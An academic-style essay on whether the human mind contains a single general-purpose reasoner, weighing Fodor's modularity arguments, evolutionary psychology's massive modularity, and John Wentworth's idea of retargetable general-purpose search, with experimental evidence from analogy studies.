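# Central systems versus massive modularity: does the human mind contain a single general-purpose reasoner?

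## Modules, central systems and general-purpose search

Modularity of mind is the view that the mind consists, at least in part, of modules, which are distinct mental mechanisms that each have a restricted job. Modules are usually thought to handle tasks such as seeing colours, recognising faces and parsing sentences, but whether they also do our thinking is disputed. When a person weighs evidence, solves a problem or plans a trip, the work may be done by a single reasoner that handles any subject, or by many specialised mechanisms whose combined output looks like that of a single reasoner.

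In *Modularity*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Richard Samuels (2026) traces the question to a tradition older than cognitive science, which divided the mind into faculties. Plato and Aristotle divided it by kind of work, so that one faculty of judgment would deal with mathematics, politics and music alike. Near the end of the eighteenth century, Franz Joseph Gall instead divided it by subject, with one faculty for music and another for mathematics. Gall is now remembered mostly for phrenology, and when phrenology fell into disrepute, so did the idea of faculties. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, revived Gall's idea, but only for part of the mind.

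### What a module is

The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two horizontal lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads, whose fins spread away from the line. The second line looks longer, and it still looks longer after the viewer has measured both and knows they are equal.

Fodor's explanation is that the mechanism that estimates length cannot use what the viewer learned from the ruler. He called such a mechanism encapsulated, meaning that it cannot use most of the information in the rest of the mind while it is processing. His later summary, *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), compared a module to a "special-purpose computer with a proprietary database". A module can use only that database and current sensory stimulation, and at least some information available to other mental processes is unavailable to it.

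He set perception between reflexes and thought. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you will blink, however sure you are that the friend would never hurt you. Perception is more sophisticated than a blink because it has to infer the layout of the world from patchy evidence, but it is just as unaffected by what you believe and want. A chess move, by contrast, depends on whether the player is trying to win, lose or just fool around, and on the player's beliefs about the position, the opponent and what the opponent believes.

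The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) reports that susceptibility to the illusion varies with culture and age, and that adult hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune. Years of visual experience therefore seem to shape how the mechanism develops. This is still compatible with encapsulation, which only prevents the mechanism from using a person's beliefs while they are looking.

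Fodor listed nine marks of a module. A modular system deals with a restricted subject, operates whether or not the person wants it to, works fast (in half a second or less), and is encapsulated. Its intermediate steps are inaccessible to the rest of the mind, and its outputs are shallow, at the level of "dog" or "chair" rather than "proton". It has its own fixed brain circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops on a characteristic timetable. Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of these marks to an interesting extent, though he treated encapsulation as more or less essential.

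### Which questions, and which information

Domain specificity and encapsulation, two of the nine marks, are easy to confuse. A system is domain-specific if it answers questions only about a restricted subject, and domain-general otherwise. Encapsulation concerns the information a system can consult to reach an answer.

A mechanism can be specialised without being restricted in the information it can use. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, borrow an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker: a search engine does one specialised job but can draw on the whole Internet. Similarly, a mental mechanism that only detected cheating in social exchanges might still use everything a person remembered about the people involved.

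The reverse case is a device that applies only the rule modus ponens: from "if P then Q" and "P", conclude "Q". It looks domain-general because it works whether P is about whales or mortgages, yet it needs no information beyond the two premises. Fodor would call its domain general. Barrett and Kurzban disagree, because for them a domain is whatever set of inputs a mechanism can formally process, and this rule accepts only statements of a certain form. By their definition every mechanism is domain-specific, since every mechanism has some input format, and they accept that no natural line separates the specific from the general. Defining a domain as a subject, in the ordinary sense, is more useful for asking whether one reasoner handles many subjects, and by that definition the modus ponens device is domain-general.

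### The two positions

Fodor held that modules handle perception and language, and that central systems then combine the outputs of perception with memory to form beliefs and solve problems. He argued that central systems are not modular because they can draw on anything a person knows. A large part of his argument is isotropy, his word for the way any known fact may bear on any hypothesis.

Massive modularity is the view that the mind consists entirely or almost entirely of modules, including the parts that reason and plan. Its defenders, many of them evolutionary psychologists, argue that natural selection favoured specialised mechanisms for the many different problems human ancestors had to solve.

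The number of modules in the second picture can be very large. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, have described "hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". Dan Sperber called his own 1994 version of the thesis "extremist" in *In defense of massive modularity* (2001).

The two camps mean different things by "module". Peter Carruthers, the philosopher who has defended massive modularity at greatest length, says the thesis would not be remotely plausible if it were about modules in Fodor's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that encapsulation, the mark Fodor cared about most, is missing from Carruthers's list of a module's features. Barrett and Kurzban require only functional specialisation, by which they mean that evolution shaped the mechanism to do a particular job. They add that asking whether a system "is or is not"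 modular is not useful, and that researchers should ask what inputs it takes and how it processes them. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, go further and call the whole debate ill-posed. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, still states the hypothesis simply as the claim that all or most cognitive mechanisms are modular, but the strength of that claim depends on what "modular" means.

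On the loosest reading of "module", any mechanism with a function counts as one. A mechanism that evolved to make plans, on any subject and for any goal, would therefore be a module, so calling the mind modular in this sense doesn't settle whether people have such a mechanism. It is more helpful to describe what the mechanism would have to do, and a fairly exact description comes from outside psychology.

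### Wentworth's general-purpose search

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a method for doing this. If a trained AI system plans using an internal search process that takes a goal as input, then people with good enough tools for reading the system's internals could find that process and set the goal directly. Many readers were unsure what he meant by "search". He gave a definition in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), with human beings as an example.

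He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not solve every possible problem, and it covers only planning. Gathering information, building a picture of the world and carrying out the plan are other parts of problem-solving.

His main illustration is finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle. A crude program could generate whole routes at random and throw away the bad ones. Standard path-finding algorithms do something better. The one he mentions, A* (pronounced "A star"), builds up partial routes, to San Francisco, say, or Sacramento or Portland, and at each step extends the one that ends at the place n with the lowest value of

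f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the distance travelled to reach n and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. The estimate comes from solving an easier problem. Ignore the roads, and the shortest way from n to Seattle is a straight line, whose length takes no searching to find. Wentworth calls this relaxing the problem: drop most of the constraints, solve what is left, and use the answer as a guide to the full version.

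Nothing in the procedure is peculiar to Seattle. Give it another destination and it finds another route. Wentworth's word for this is retargetable: the process can work towards a different goal when someone changes only the goal given to it. The property pays off inside a single search as well. The leg from Los Angeles to Sacramento is a path-finding problem in its own right, so the process can call itself with those two endpoints and use the result in the longer route. A process with Seattle built into it could not do that. Recursion on subproblems therefore gives even a system with one fixed ultimate goal a use for a planner whose goal can vary. (Wentworth also argues that evolution and machine training both favour compact, general mechanisms of this kind.)

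Efficient planning needs rules of thumb, and these tend to be specialised, which raises a worry about general-purpose search. Straight-line distance, for example, can help someone plan a route but not moderate an online debate. Wentworth replies that relaxation is a general method for producing such rules, and that many of them depend more on a person's circumstances than on the goal. Someone short of time does well to look for a free slot in the calendar first, whether they want to arrange a meeting, exercise or see a film.

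### The evidence from one man's jobs

Wentworth's evidence that people have a process like this is the range of tasks done by a man he calls Benito. He lists twelve that Benito had to do over a couple of years, including building a prototype of an office, resolving neighbours' complaints at a party, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation policies for the web forum LessWrong, shipping books abroad by Christmas, and choosing which of hundreds of applicants to hire on trial. According to Wentworth, who says he is one of Benito's users, Benito did most of these tasks only once and did them decently.

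The post concludes from this that people seem to have a general-purpose problem-solving "capability". Wentworth had drawn a stronger conclusion from the same list in an exchange with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in the comments on the earlier post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*: "there's clearly a retargetable search subprocess in there".

A capability is different from a subprocess, as Samuels points out about the old faculties. People can play chess, balance a chequebook and book flights online, but no one supposes that each ability has its own faculty. Nor can we safely infer from one broad ability that a single mechanism produces it. Descartes denied that there was any faculty of judgment because he thought judgments came from the will and the intellect working together. Fodor opens his book with the remark that, on the faculty psychologist's view, observable behaviour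 is "an interaction effect par excellence", the joint product of several mechanisms.

Perhaps a single planner in Benito's head found beds for the 13 people by breaking the goal into parts and working through them. Or perhaps one mechanism kept track of who might do him a favour, another of what each guest would put up with, and another of the number of beds, with the output of each triggering the next. An observer would see the same phone calls and the same 13 beds in both cases. Many specialised mechanisms could produce the whole range of Benito's work, however long the list of jobs.

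The list counts against some theories. Since Benito did most of these things only once, he cannot have had a ready-made routine for each. Believers in massive modularity therefore have to explain how old mechanisms combine to handle new tasks, much as a speaker makes new sentences from familiar words. But the list covers one case, reported by a satisfied user, and most of its twelve items involve mainly writing, scheduling and dealing with people. To distinguish a single planner from many specialized mechanisms, researchers need other evidence, such as whether different abilities fail together after brain damage or vary together across people.

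### The grocery trip

Wentworth also describes what human planning is like from the inside. Someone needs groceries, and there are a dozen shops around town, so the choice of shop can wait. The calendar is tight, so the planner looks for a free slot first and then picks a shop near whatever comes before or after it. Frozen food has to go straight into the freezer, so the planner shops on the way home, probably towards the end of the day. The planner deals with the tightest constraint first and leaves the details for later, without ever comparing complete trips.

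This sketch is plausible and resembles what A* does with a relaxed problem. It is a different kind of evidence from Benito's jobs, where other people could check whether the books arrived by Christmas. The steps of the grocery trip are a reconstruction of thinking from within, and Wentworth labels them "mostly at the subconscious level", so they are a hypothesis about the planner's mind rather than an introspective report. Introspective reports could not settle the matter anyway, because introspection does not reach a module's intermediate steps. A person whose plans came from fifty modules might be aware only of a plan taking shape, just as a person with a single reasoner would be.

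### Four requirements

Wentworth plainly means more by general-purpose search than his definition literally states. The definition covers only the input, a goal, and the output, a plan. A collection of modules can also take in goals and return plans, so on a literal reading every competent adult performs general-purpose search, and the claim tells us nothing about how the mind is built. But Wentworth expects to find "a reusable general-purpose search module" inside trained AI systems, and his alignment proposal requires a particular process whose goal people can reset. Applied to the human mind, his definition and his use of it imply four requirements.

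1. One mechanism is shared across subjects. This comes from "reusable": the process that plans the shopping is the one that plans the hiring. A mind with a social planner and a separate route planner would fail here.

2. The mechanism accepts a broad class of problems. A route-finder takes any start and end point on its map, but it cannot begin on a complaint from the neighbours.

3. It takes its goal as a changeable input. This is retargetability. A mechanism built only to avoid predators may be very good at planning escapes, and nobody can set it to planning a party.

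4. It does much of the planning itself. A switchboard that accepted any goal and passed it to the right specialist would meet the other three requirements while planning nothing. The word is "much" and not "all", because Wentworth allows the search to rely on specialised rules of thumb and stored solutions.

A general-purpose reasoner is a single mechanism in the human mind that meets all four.

The list of requirements for a planner does not include access to everything a person knows. A planner could meet them all while working from a small set of facts that other mechanisms had picked out for it, as A* works from a map and two endpoints. Fodor claims that central systems can draw on any belief when they settle what else to believe. But these systems produce beliefs, and a mechanism for forming beliefs need not take a goal as input. Fodor also did not say that there was only one such mechanism.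 He wrote of central systems in the plural, and in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* he admitted that so little was known about the higher faculties that it was hard even to say which ones there were.

Fodor and Wentworth are therefore making different claims, and either could be right while the other is wrong. Several mechanisms might share the work of planning even if thinking is unencapsulated, as Fodor held. If thinking is encapsulated, one of the encapsulated mechanisms might still be a planner that takes any goal.

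## Fodor's case that thinking is not modular

Fodor defends his view of central systems in Part IV of *The Modularity of Mind*. He first argues that some mechanisms must deal with more than one subject, because the outputs of separate modules have to be combined somewhere. He then argues that these mechanisms are unencapsulated, which is much harder to show.

### Where the outputs of modules meet

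Someone who has measured the two Müller-Lyer lines still sees them as unequal but believes that they are equal. Some mechanism must have weighed how the lines look against the memory of measuring them and favored the measurement. Fodor calls this process the fixation of perceptual belief. Since a visual module works with less information than the person has, its output often needs correcting, and whatever corrects it must have access to both the senses and memory.

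Fodor's next example is speech. People can describe what they see, hear and remember, so the mechanisms that produce speech must be able to use the results of vision, hearing and memory.

The last example is action. Our desires do not affect perception, and Fodor thinks this is just as well, because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals". But a thirsty person who sees a stream walks towards it, so information about the stream must interact with the desire for water at some point after perception has finished. Fodor regards decision theory, which derives the best action from probabilities and preferences, as a theory of this interaction.

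These arguments are convincing but establish fairly little. A mechanism that uses the outputs of both vision and memory handles more than one subject, but it might still lack access to most of what the person knows. There could also be separate mechanisms for correcting perception, producing speech and choosing actions. Fodor claims only that central systems are less domain-specific than the modules that feed them. He says the interesting question is whether they are modular in other ways.

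### The analogy with science

Fodor admitted that there was "practically no direct evidence" on whether thinking is modular. Psychologists could divide intelligence roughly into verbal and spatial abilities and connect these loosely with the two halves of the brain. But such divisions might only reflect the modules for language and vision, and they are weak evidence about thinking itself. Fodor therefore turned to an analogy.

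Fodor assumed that central systems settle what a person believes by inferences in which the evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Most of these inferences are unconscious, and people knew almost nothing about them, but scientists make the same kind of inference openly, and philosophers had studied how they do it. In his summary of the book, Fodor calls scientific discovery the higher mental processes "writ large". He identified and named two features of the way scientists confirm hypotheses.

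Confirmation in science is isotropic, meaning that any established fact may turn out to be relevant to any hypothesis. In principle, Fodor wrote, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we could see how to connect them. *So How Does the Mind Work?* (Pinker, 2005), a reply to Fodor's later attack on evolutionary psychology, gives an example. Someone's definition of art may depend on whether all cultures have art, which may depend on how early people began to make it, which may depend on the radiocarbon dates of cave paintings. A change in the physics of radioactive decay could therefore alter that definition of art.

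Fodor thought scientists have good reason to work like this. The world is a connected causal system, and nobody knows in advance how the connections run, so it would be a mistake to fix which facts can count for or against a theory. He saw the purest form of isotropy in analogies, as when physicists used what they knew about the flow of water to understand electricity, or modelled the atom on the solar system. An encapsulated system could not draw such analogies, because it would have no access to information about the other subject.

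Confirmation is also Quinean, a term that comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who described our knowledge as a single fabric that touches experience only at its edges. How well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on properties of the whole body of belief, such as its simplicity. In Fodor's example, if confirmation is isotropic, a fact about photosynthesis in algae might help decide between two theories in astrophysics. If confirmation is Quinean, scientists may have better grounds for accepting one of the theories even when both make the same predictions about algae and everything else that anyone can think of testing, because one is simpler or disturbs less of what they already believe. Nobody can measure these properties by looking at the theory alone.

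Fodor gave an everyday example of this much later, in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), and Pinker quotes it. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago, but not if you meant to drive. The thought is the same in both cases, so how much it complicates your plans must depend on what else you have in mind.

Set out in steps, the argument goes as follows.

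1. Central systems settle what a person believes, using inferences in which evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it.
2. Scientists settle beliefs by the same kind of inference, and in science the process is isotropic and Quinean.
3. The process has the same two features in an individual mind.
4. So central systems settle beliefs in an isotropic and Quinean way.
5. No encapsulated system can do that, because it cannot consult facts outside its own database or take account of a person's beliefs as a whole.
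6. Modules are encapsulated.
7. So central systems are not modules.

Step 6 limits the argument's target, so an evolutionary psychologist who requires only that a module be functionally specialised can agree that thinking is isotropic and still call the mind massively modular. Step 5 is about a single system. It leaves open whether many encapsulated mechanisms could have the same effect by passing results to one another, which a later section discusses. Step 3 needs the most support because it applies a fact about science to one person's thinking.

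### The robot that telephones Mary

Fodor saw this and looked for support that did not depend on the analogy. He found it in the trouble AI researchers were having with ordinary problem-solving, which was what he would expect if thinking were isotropic and Quinean.

Fodor imagines a robot that has to telephone Mary to find out whether she will be late for dinner. It looks up her number in the directory and begins to dial. Dialling changes many things. The line is no longer free for incoming calls, the robot's fingers have moved, the dial tone has stopped, and something has happened in a telephone company's computer. The robot cannot keep track of all these changes, but it should keep track of some, because it may later act on beliefs that they have made false.

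Suppose Mary's number is 222-2222. As the robot dials, it registers that its action may have made some of its beliefs out of date, including its belief about Mary's number. So it stops dialling and looks the number up again. When it starts to dial again, the same thing happens. Unless the robot can assume that some actions leave some of its beliefs unaffected, it will never finish the call.

A programmer might try to give the robot a rule for choosing which beliefs to check. Fodor goes through the obvious candidates:

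- A fixed list will not work, because the beliefs that need checking depend on the action and the circumstances. Dialling Mary's number does not change it, but a call to the telephone company might.
- New beliefs do not arrive with labels showing which old beliefs they affect. People are often surprised by what follows from things they already know.
- Checking only the most recent beliefs, or the most general, or those whose content resembles a description of the action, would miss some that matter.

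He then asks the reader to suppose that the robot is a scientist and its action is an experiment. The robot's problem of deciding which beliefs to revise is now the same as the philosopher's problem of deciding what the experiment confirms.

This is Fodor's version of the frame problem. The name comes from a 1969 paper by the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who were working on the narrower puzzle of how to describe in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged, such as the colour of a box that is moved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, that technical puzzle is more or less solved. Fodor's robot belongs to a broader problem that philosophers took from it, about how a creature with many beliefs keeps them roughly accurate as it acts. By 1987 Fodor was describing his version as Hamlet's problem,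 that of "when to stop thinking". Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call it "the loosest and grandest" of the reinterpretations and say his concerns are badly framed but worth addressing.

The robot example shows that no simple boundary marks off the beliefs an action might affect, but it is weaker evidence about how people think. People telephone their friends without getting stuck, perhaps because they can draw on everything they know. It could equally be because they check only a few things that usually matter, even though they sometimes miss something. A later section, on whether such thinking is computable at all, covers Fodor's reasons for doubting that rough methods would be enough.

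Fodor proposed, half in jest, "Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science": the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. Good arguments that thinking is not modular should therefore be unwelcome to psychologists, since modules may be the only part of the mind they have much hope of understanding.

### Thought without fixed wiring

Fodor also drew a prediction about the brain from this argument. A permanent connection between two brain areas makes it easy for information to pass between them. It also gives each area better access to the other than to the rest of the brain, which is useful only if the area repeatedly needs the same sort of information, as a module for parsing sentences does. A system that may need any fact at any time gains nothing from permanent connections to particular areas, and would do better with connections that change from moment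 to moment to suit the task.

Fodor therefore expected stable neural architecture for perception and language, but none for thought. He believed the science of his day supported this. Neurologists could say which parts of the brain handled vision and speech, while in the large remaining areas of cortex the connections seemed to run in every direction. The September 1979 issue of *Scientific American*, which was devoted to the brain, had articles on perception and language but none on thought. Fodor suggested that this was because there was no such architecture to find.

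Fodor admitted that all this was impressionistic, and a magazine's table of contents is poor evidence, because researchers may not have got round to studying thought yet. Brain imaging has since made proper tests possible, and a later section reports them. The prediction separates Fodor's central systems from the general-purpose reasoner more sharply than his other claims do. If people had a single planner that always used the same brain regions, that would fit Wentworth's view well and count against Fodor's.

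### Is one mind like a whole science?

Pinker attacks Fodor's analogy between science and common sense. Thousands of scientists, working over centuries, produce the inferences that Fodor admires. They use mathematics and instruments, pool their results in journals and criticise one another's mistakes, and historians then leave out most of the false starts. By contrast, one person makes a common-sense inference in a few seconds. One of Fodor's examples in the 2000 book is the discovery that metals need not be solid, and Pinker doubts that a typical person would arrive at it alone and unprompted.

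He is just as unimpressed by Fodor's example of the trip to Chicago. He points out that even a very stupid program could check the wind before sailing and skip the check before driving. If that is fair, this everyday example is too easy to show anything special about thinking, and Fodor's difficult examples don't come from everyday thinking.

Pinker quotes Fodor conceding in 2000 the possible objection that science is social, while ordinary thinking goes on "in single heads". Fodor answered only that he found it "wildly implausible" that the structure of human cognition had changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker calls this a non sequitur, since his own comparison was between a mind and an institution, not between minds before and after the rise of science.

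A better argument, close to Fodor's, is that scientists have ordinary human brains, and somebody had to be the first to think of electricity as a fluid. If people's thinking were sealed off by subject, no journal or conference could have produced that thought. This is a good reason to believe that individuals can connect distant subjects, but a poor one to believe that they do so readily. In a community of thousands, one person can notice a connection and teach it to the rest, so science as a whole can be far more isotropic than any of the people in it.

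Fuller and Samuels (2014), in *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition*, argue more generally that Fodor confuses several claims about the holism of scientific inference because he does not keep different types of theory about it apart. This is easy to do with the word "isotropic", which could express any of three claims. The first is that any fact could be evidence for any hypothesis, which is a claim about evidence and would be true even if there were no minds. The second is that a careful scientist ought to consider all the relevant evidence. The third is that scientists, or people in general, can actually find and use that evidence. Fodor did distinguish isotropy as a rule for scientists from isotropy as a description of what they do, and he thought it held in both senses. But only the third claim bears on how the mind is built, and the example of botany and astronomy mainly supports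 the first.

Sheldon Chow (2016) defends the comparison in *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference*, replying that Fuller and Samuels overlook subtleties in Fodor's arguments and are wrong to deny that the analogy is useful. But Chow concludes that everyday thinking is like scientific inference, though not in precisely the way Fodor claims, so even a sympathetic reader does not accept step 3 as it stands. To know how far step 3 holds, we need to see how individual people use what they know about one subject when thinking about another.

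### The general and the tumour

Gick and Holyoak, psychologists at the University of Michigan, tested this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), three years before Fodor's book appeared. They gave students a medical problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue on the way to it. Weak rays would harm neither. The students had to work out how the doctor could use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue.

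A good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up to a strong dose only where they meet. Few people think of it. In Duncker's research, only 2 of 42 people did, both with prompting from the experimenter.

Some of the Michigan students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all arrive together.

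In one experiment, students worked from booklets that told them the story might give them hints. Of those who had read about the attack on the fortress, 76 per cent proposed converging rays, compared with 8 per cent of students who had read no story. Another group read a version in which the general divides his army in the same way, but to stage an impressive parade. This story had much less in common with the medical problem, yet 49 per cent still found the solution. When people know that a story is relevant, they are good at applying an idea from warfare to medicine, which fits what Fodor calls the mind's "passion for the analogical".

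People are much worse at noticing for themselves that a story is relevant. In a further experiment, 27 students memorised three stories for what they thought was a recall test. The attack on the fortress came second, between a story about wine merchants and one about identical twins. After a short break they received the tumour problem. Twelve of them also read a sentence saying that one of the earlier stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 (92 per cent) solved it. Of the 15 who did not get the hint, only 3 (20 per cent) did. Two of those three gave partial solutions and reported that they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student had noticed the connection unaided. Forgetting does not explain the difference, because the two groups had recalled the fortress story equally well, at about 32 and 34 of its 43 component statements.

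Gick and Holyoak then made the task easier by using the fortress story alone. Without a hint, 41 per cent of the students who memorised it before seeing the problem found the solution. Others tried the problem first, then memorised the story and tried again, and 35 per cent of them found the solution on the second attempt. After both groups were told to use the story, the total rose to 76 per cent. In a control group that memorised an irrelevant story, one student in ten found the solution, and did so before reading the story.

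These were small groups of students working on a single problem, and Gick and Holyoak warn against generalising too far, but the basic result has held up. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the study at Purdue University and again found that students did significantly better with a hint. *Analogy*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists as a general finding that people often fail to retrieve a similar case even when researchers can show that it is in their memory.

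Gick and Holyoak wrote that what the students had learned from the story "seemed to be encapsulated", but they were not using the word in Fodor's sense. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who have been told they are equal, but the students needed only a vague sentence, which did not say which story to use or how, and nearly all of them could then use what they had learned. So their thinking was open to knowledge from another subject, as Fodor's conclusion requires.

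The results do count against the idea that makes the conclusion attractive, that a person weighs each question against everything they know. Most of the students knew a story that would have solved the problem, had gone over it within the past hour, and did not think of it. We should expect this if people search a small part of memory, chosen by cues such as the topic, and search further when someone tells them where to look. A single reasoner might search like this, and so might a group of modules that share a memory.

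### Thoughts that a mind cannot have

At the end of his book, Fodor argued that a mind able to bring any fact to bear on any question could still have limits other than time and memory. He used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the mind's structure limits the problems people can solve, and therefore what they can know. In his view, whether a mind is bounded in this way is a separate question from whether it is modular, though many writers assumed that a modular mind would be bounded and a non-modular one would not.

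Encapsulation limits the evidence a system can use to judge a hypothesis, while boundedness limits which hypotheses a mind can form at all. A mind might be isotropic about every hypothesis it could form and still be unable to form the right one. If people built all their ideas out of sensations, as David Hume believed, they could compare any of their beliefs with any others, but they could not think about anything that required ideas of another kind.

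Fodor thought that some such limit was very likely. Every theory of the mind has to assume some built-in structure, because things without any, such as bricks, do not learn or believe anything. It is hard to see how a structure could make some thoughts possible without ruling out others. This argument does not establish where the limits are, or whether they affect anything people care about. It does mean that a system can be non-modular without being able to solve every problem. Wentworth, too, requires only the ability to solve a fairly broad range of problems.

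Fodor's case therefore only partly supports the existence of a general-purpose reasoner. Of the four requirements, it most strongly supports the first, that one mechanism is shared across subjects. Something has to combine the outputs of vision, hearing and memory, and the students who applied an idea about a fortress to a tumour were plainly reasoning across subjects. But the argument gives no reason to think that a single mechanism does all the combining. It also gives some support to the second requirement, a broad class of problems, but only for problems about what to believe.

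For the third, a goal that can change while the mechanism stays the same, Fodor offers only his remark that perception and desire must come together somewhere before we act. That is also true of a frog catching a fly, so it does not show that a person could give the same mechanism a new goal. He offers nothing on the fourth, what does the planning, because the robot already has its plan before its problems arise: look up the number, dial it, and ask Mary about dinner.

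## The evolutionary case that thinking is modular too

Evolutionary psychologists start from how the mind came to exist, whereas Fodor reasoned from what thinking can do to how it must work. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that natural selection is the only known process that builds complex, well-organised machinery, and that it responds only to recurring problems. Our ancestors had to find food, navigate, choose mates, raise children, exchange favours, and avoid predators, poisonous plants and incest. Cosmides and Tooby therefore expect the mind to contain mechanisms that fit these problems and may not work for others.

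They argue mainly against a view they attribute to most twentieth-century social science, rather than against Fodor. On this view, the mind starts as a blank slate and fills up through a few general mechanisms, with names like "learning" and "reasoning", that treat every subject alike. They argue that a mind with only such mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. They accept that some mechanisms may be domain-general, as long as specialised ones surround them, and in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007) think the mind probably has a number of domain-general mechanisms. Their arguments could therefore succeed completely and still leave room for one general planner among the specialised mechanisms.

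### Specialists and generalists

The engineering argument is that one device can rarely do two different jobs as well as two devices can. A single organ that both pumped blood and removed poisons would have to compromise on each job, so selection tends to produce separate organs, such as the heart and the liver. Cosmides and Tooby expect the same of the mind, because a mechanism that exploits the regular features of one kind of problem will outperform one that ignores them.

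Supporters of the evolutionary case use the example of the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. On hearing the leopard call, a vervet climbs a tree. For an eagle it looks up or dives into the bushes, and for a snake it stands on its hind legs and searches the grass. A single alarm would be less useful because listeners would not know which of these to do. This is a good reason for vervets to have three signals and three responses, but a weaker reason for them to have three mechanisms, because one mechanism could match each call to its response, much as a driver learns what the colours of a traffic light mean.

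Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, deny that selection always favours specialised mechanisms over general ones. They cite the philosopher Elliott Sober, who showed that the outcome depends on how variable the environment is, how much harm different mistakes do, and how many resources it takes to build the ability to tell situations apart. There is also evidence that the climate and social life of early hominids were highly unstable. In those conditions, they argue, selection would have favoured quick learning and flexible behaviour over fixed solutions.

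Anyone who doubts that the mind needs much specialisation should, according to Ermer and colleagues, take one ancestral problem and list everything a mechanism would have to do to solve it well. They say the list is long for most problems they know of. That may be true, but a long list might only mean that the problem requires a lot of specialised knowledge. Samuels has argued that a single reasoner could use such knowledge. The next section examines this alternative.

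### What counts as a mistake

Anything that learns by trial and error needs some way to tell success from failure. Cosmides and Tooby's second argument is that no general measure of success would have worked for our ancestors.

Suppose a general learning mechanism learns that sex is necessary for having children. It should not prompt sex at every opportunity, because children of close relatives are more likely to be unhealthy. If it learns this too and generalizes that one should avoid relatives, the person will fail to help a brother or sister in need, which also makes the family's genes less likely to be passed on. The mistake to avoid therefore differs by domain. In choosing a mate, it is having sex with relatives; in family life, it is not helping them; in trade, it is giving something up without getting the benefit; and around a hungry lion, it is offering yourself as food.

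Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the mind must have as many domain-specific mechanisms as there are domains whose standards of success cannot be compared. In a later chapter, *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2001), they imagine an engineer who builds a woman with excellent criteria for choosing food but no criteria for choosing anything else, so she might choose a giant chocolate bar as a mate.

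This is a strong argument that people need many standards of success, but a much weaker argument that they need many planners. A planner of Wentworth's kind receives a goal and looks for a way to reach it. Its goals, and the standards of success they set, have to come from elsewhere. They could come from hundreds of specialised mechanisms, including ones that make some foods attractive, some people attractive, and the thought of sex with a sibling repellent. The chocolate-bar woman lacks a mechanism for wanting the right partner. If she had one, she might use the same planner to get dinner and to arrange a date. A retargetable planner would be more useful to a creature with many different goals than to a creature with only one goal.

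Cosmides and Tooby could answer that domains differ in which methods work as well as in which outcomes are worth having. For example, knowing how people respond to flattery will not help anyone cross a river. That is true, but it is a point about the knowledge each domain requires, and Cosmides and Tooby address where knowledge comes from in their third argument.

### Lessons that nobody could learn in a lifetime

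The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear contains too little information for them to work out the grammar of their language, so they must be born knowing some of it. Philosophers call this a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Cosmides and Tooby apply it to much of human behaviour.

Their best example is how much to help one's family. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a tendency to help relatives can spread through a population only if it leads an animal to help when

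C < rB.

C is the cost to the helper and B is the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproductive success. The relatedness r is the chance that the relative carries the same gene through recent common descent. For full siblings, r is ½.

Suppose that helping her brother would lower a woman's reproductive success by 3 units and raise his by 5. Because full siblings are related by one half, his gain counts as only 2.5 for her, so selection favours a disposition in her to refuse. Her loss counts as only 1.5 for him, so selection favours a disposition in him to press for help. Their mother is equally related to both children, so she gives his gain and her daughter's loss the same weight and sides with the brother. The woman therefore cannot learn the rule for helping that selection favours in her from her family, who have an interest in teaching her a different one. She cannot discover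 it from experience either, because nothing she sees in her lifetime will show whether she helped too much or too little.

Ermer and colleagues add an example from pregnancy. Some toxins in food are harmless to an adult but can damage an embryo. A woman has almost no chance of learning which foods are dangerous, because she eats thousands of compounds a day, often does not notice an early miscarriage, and could blame a birth defect on anything that happened beforehand. Selection, however, acts on the results of many women's diets over thousands of generations. On this account, it produced pregnancy sickness, which makes women quicker to reject food early in pregnancy, when the embryo is most vulnerable, and eases later, when the need for calories matters more.

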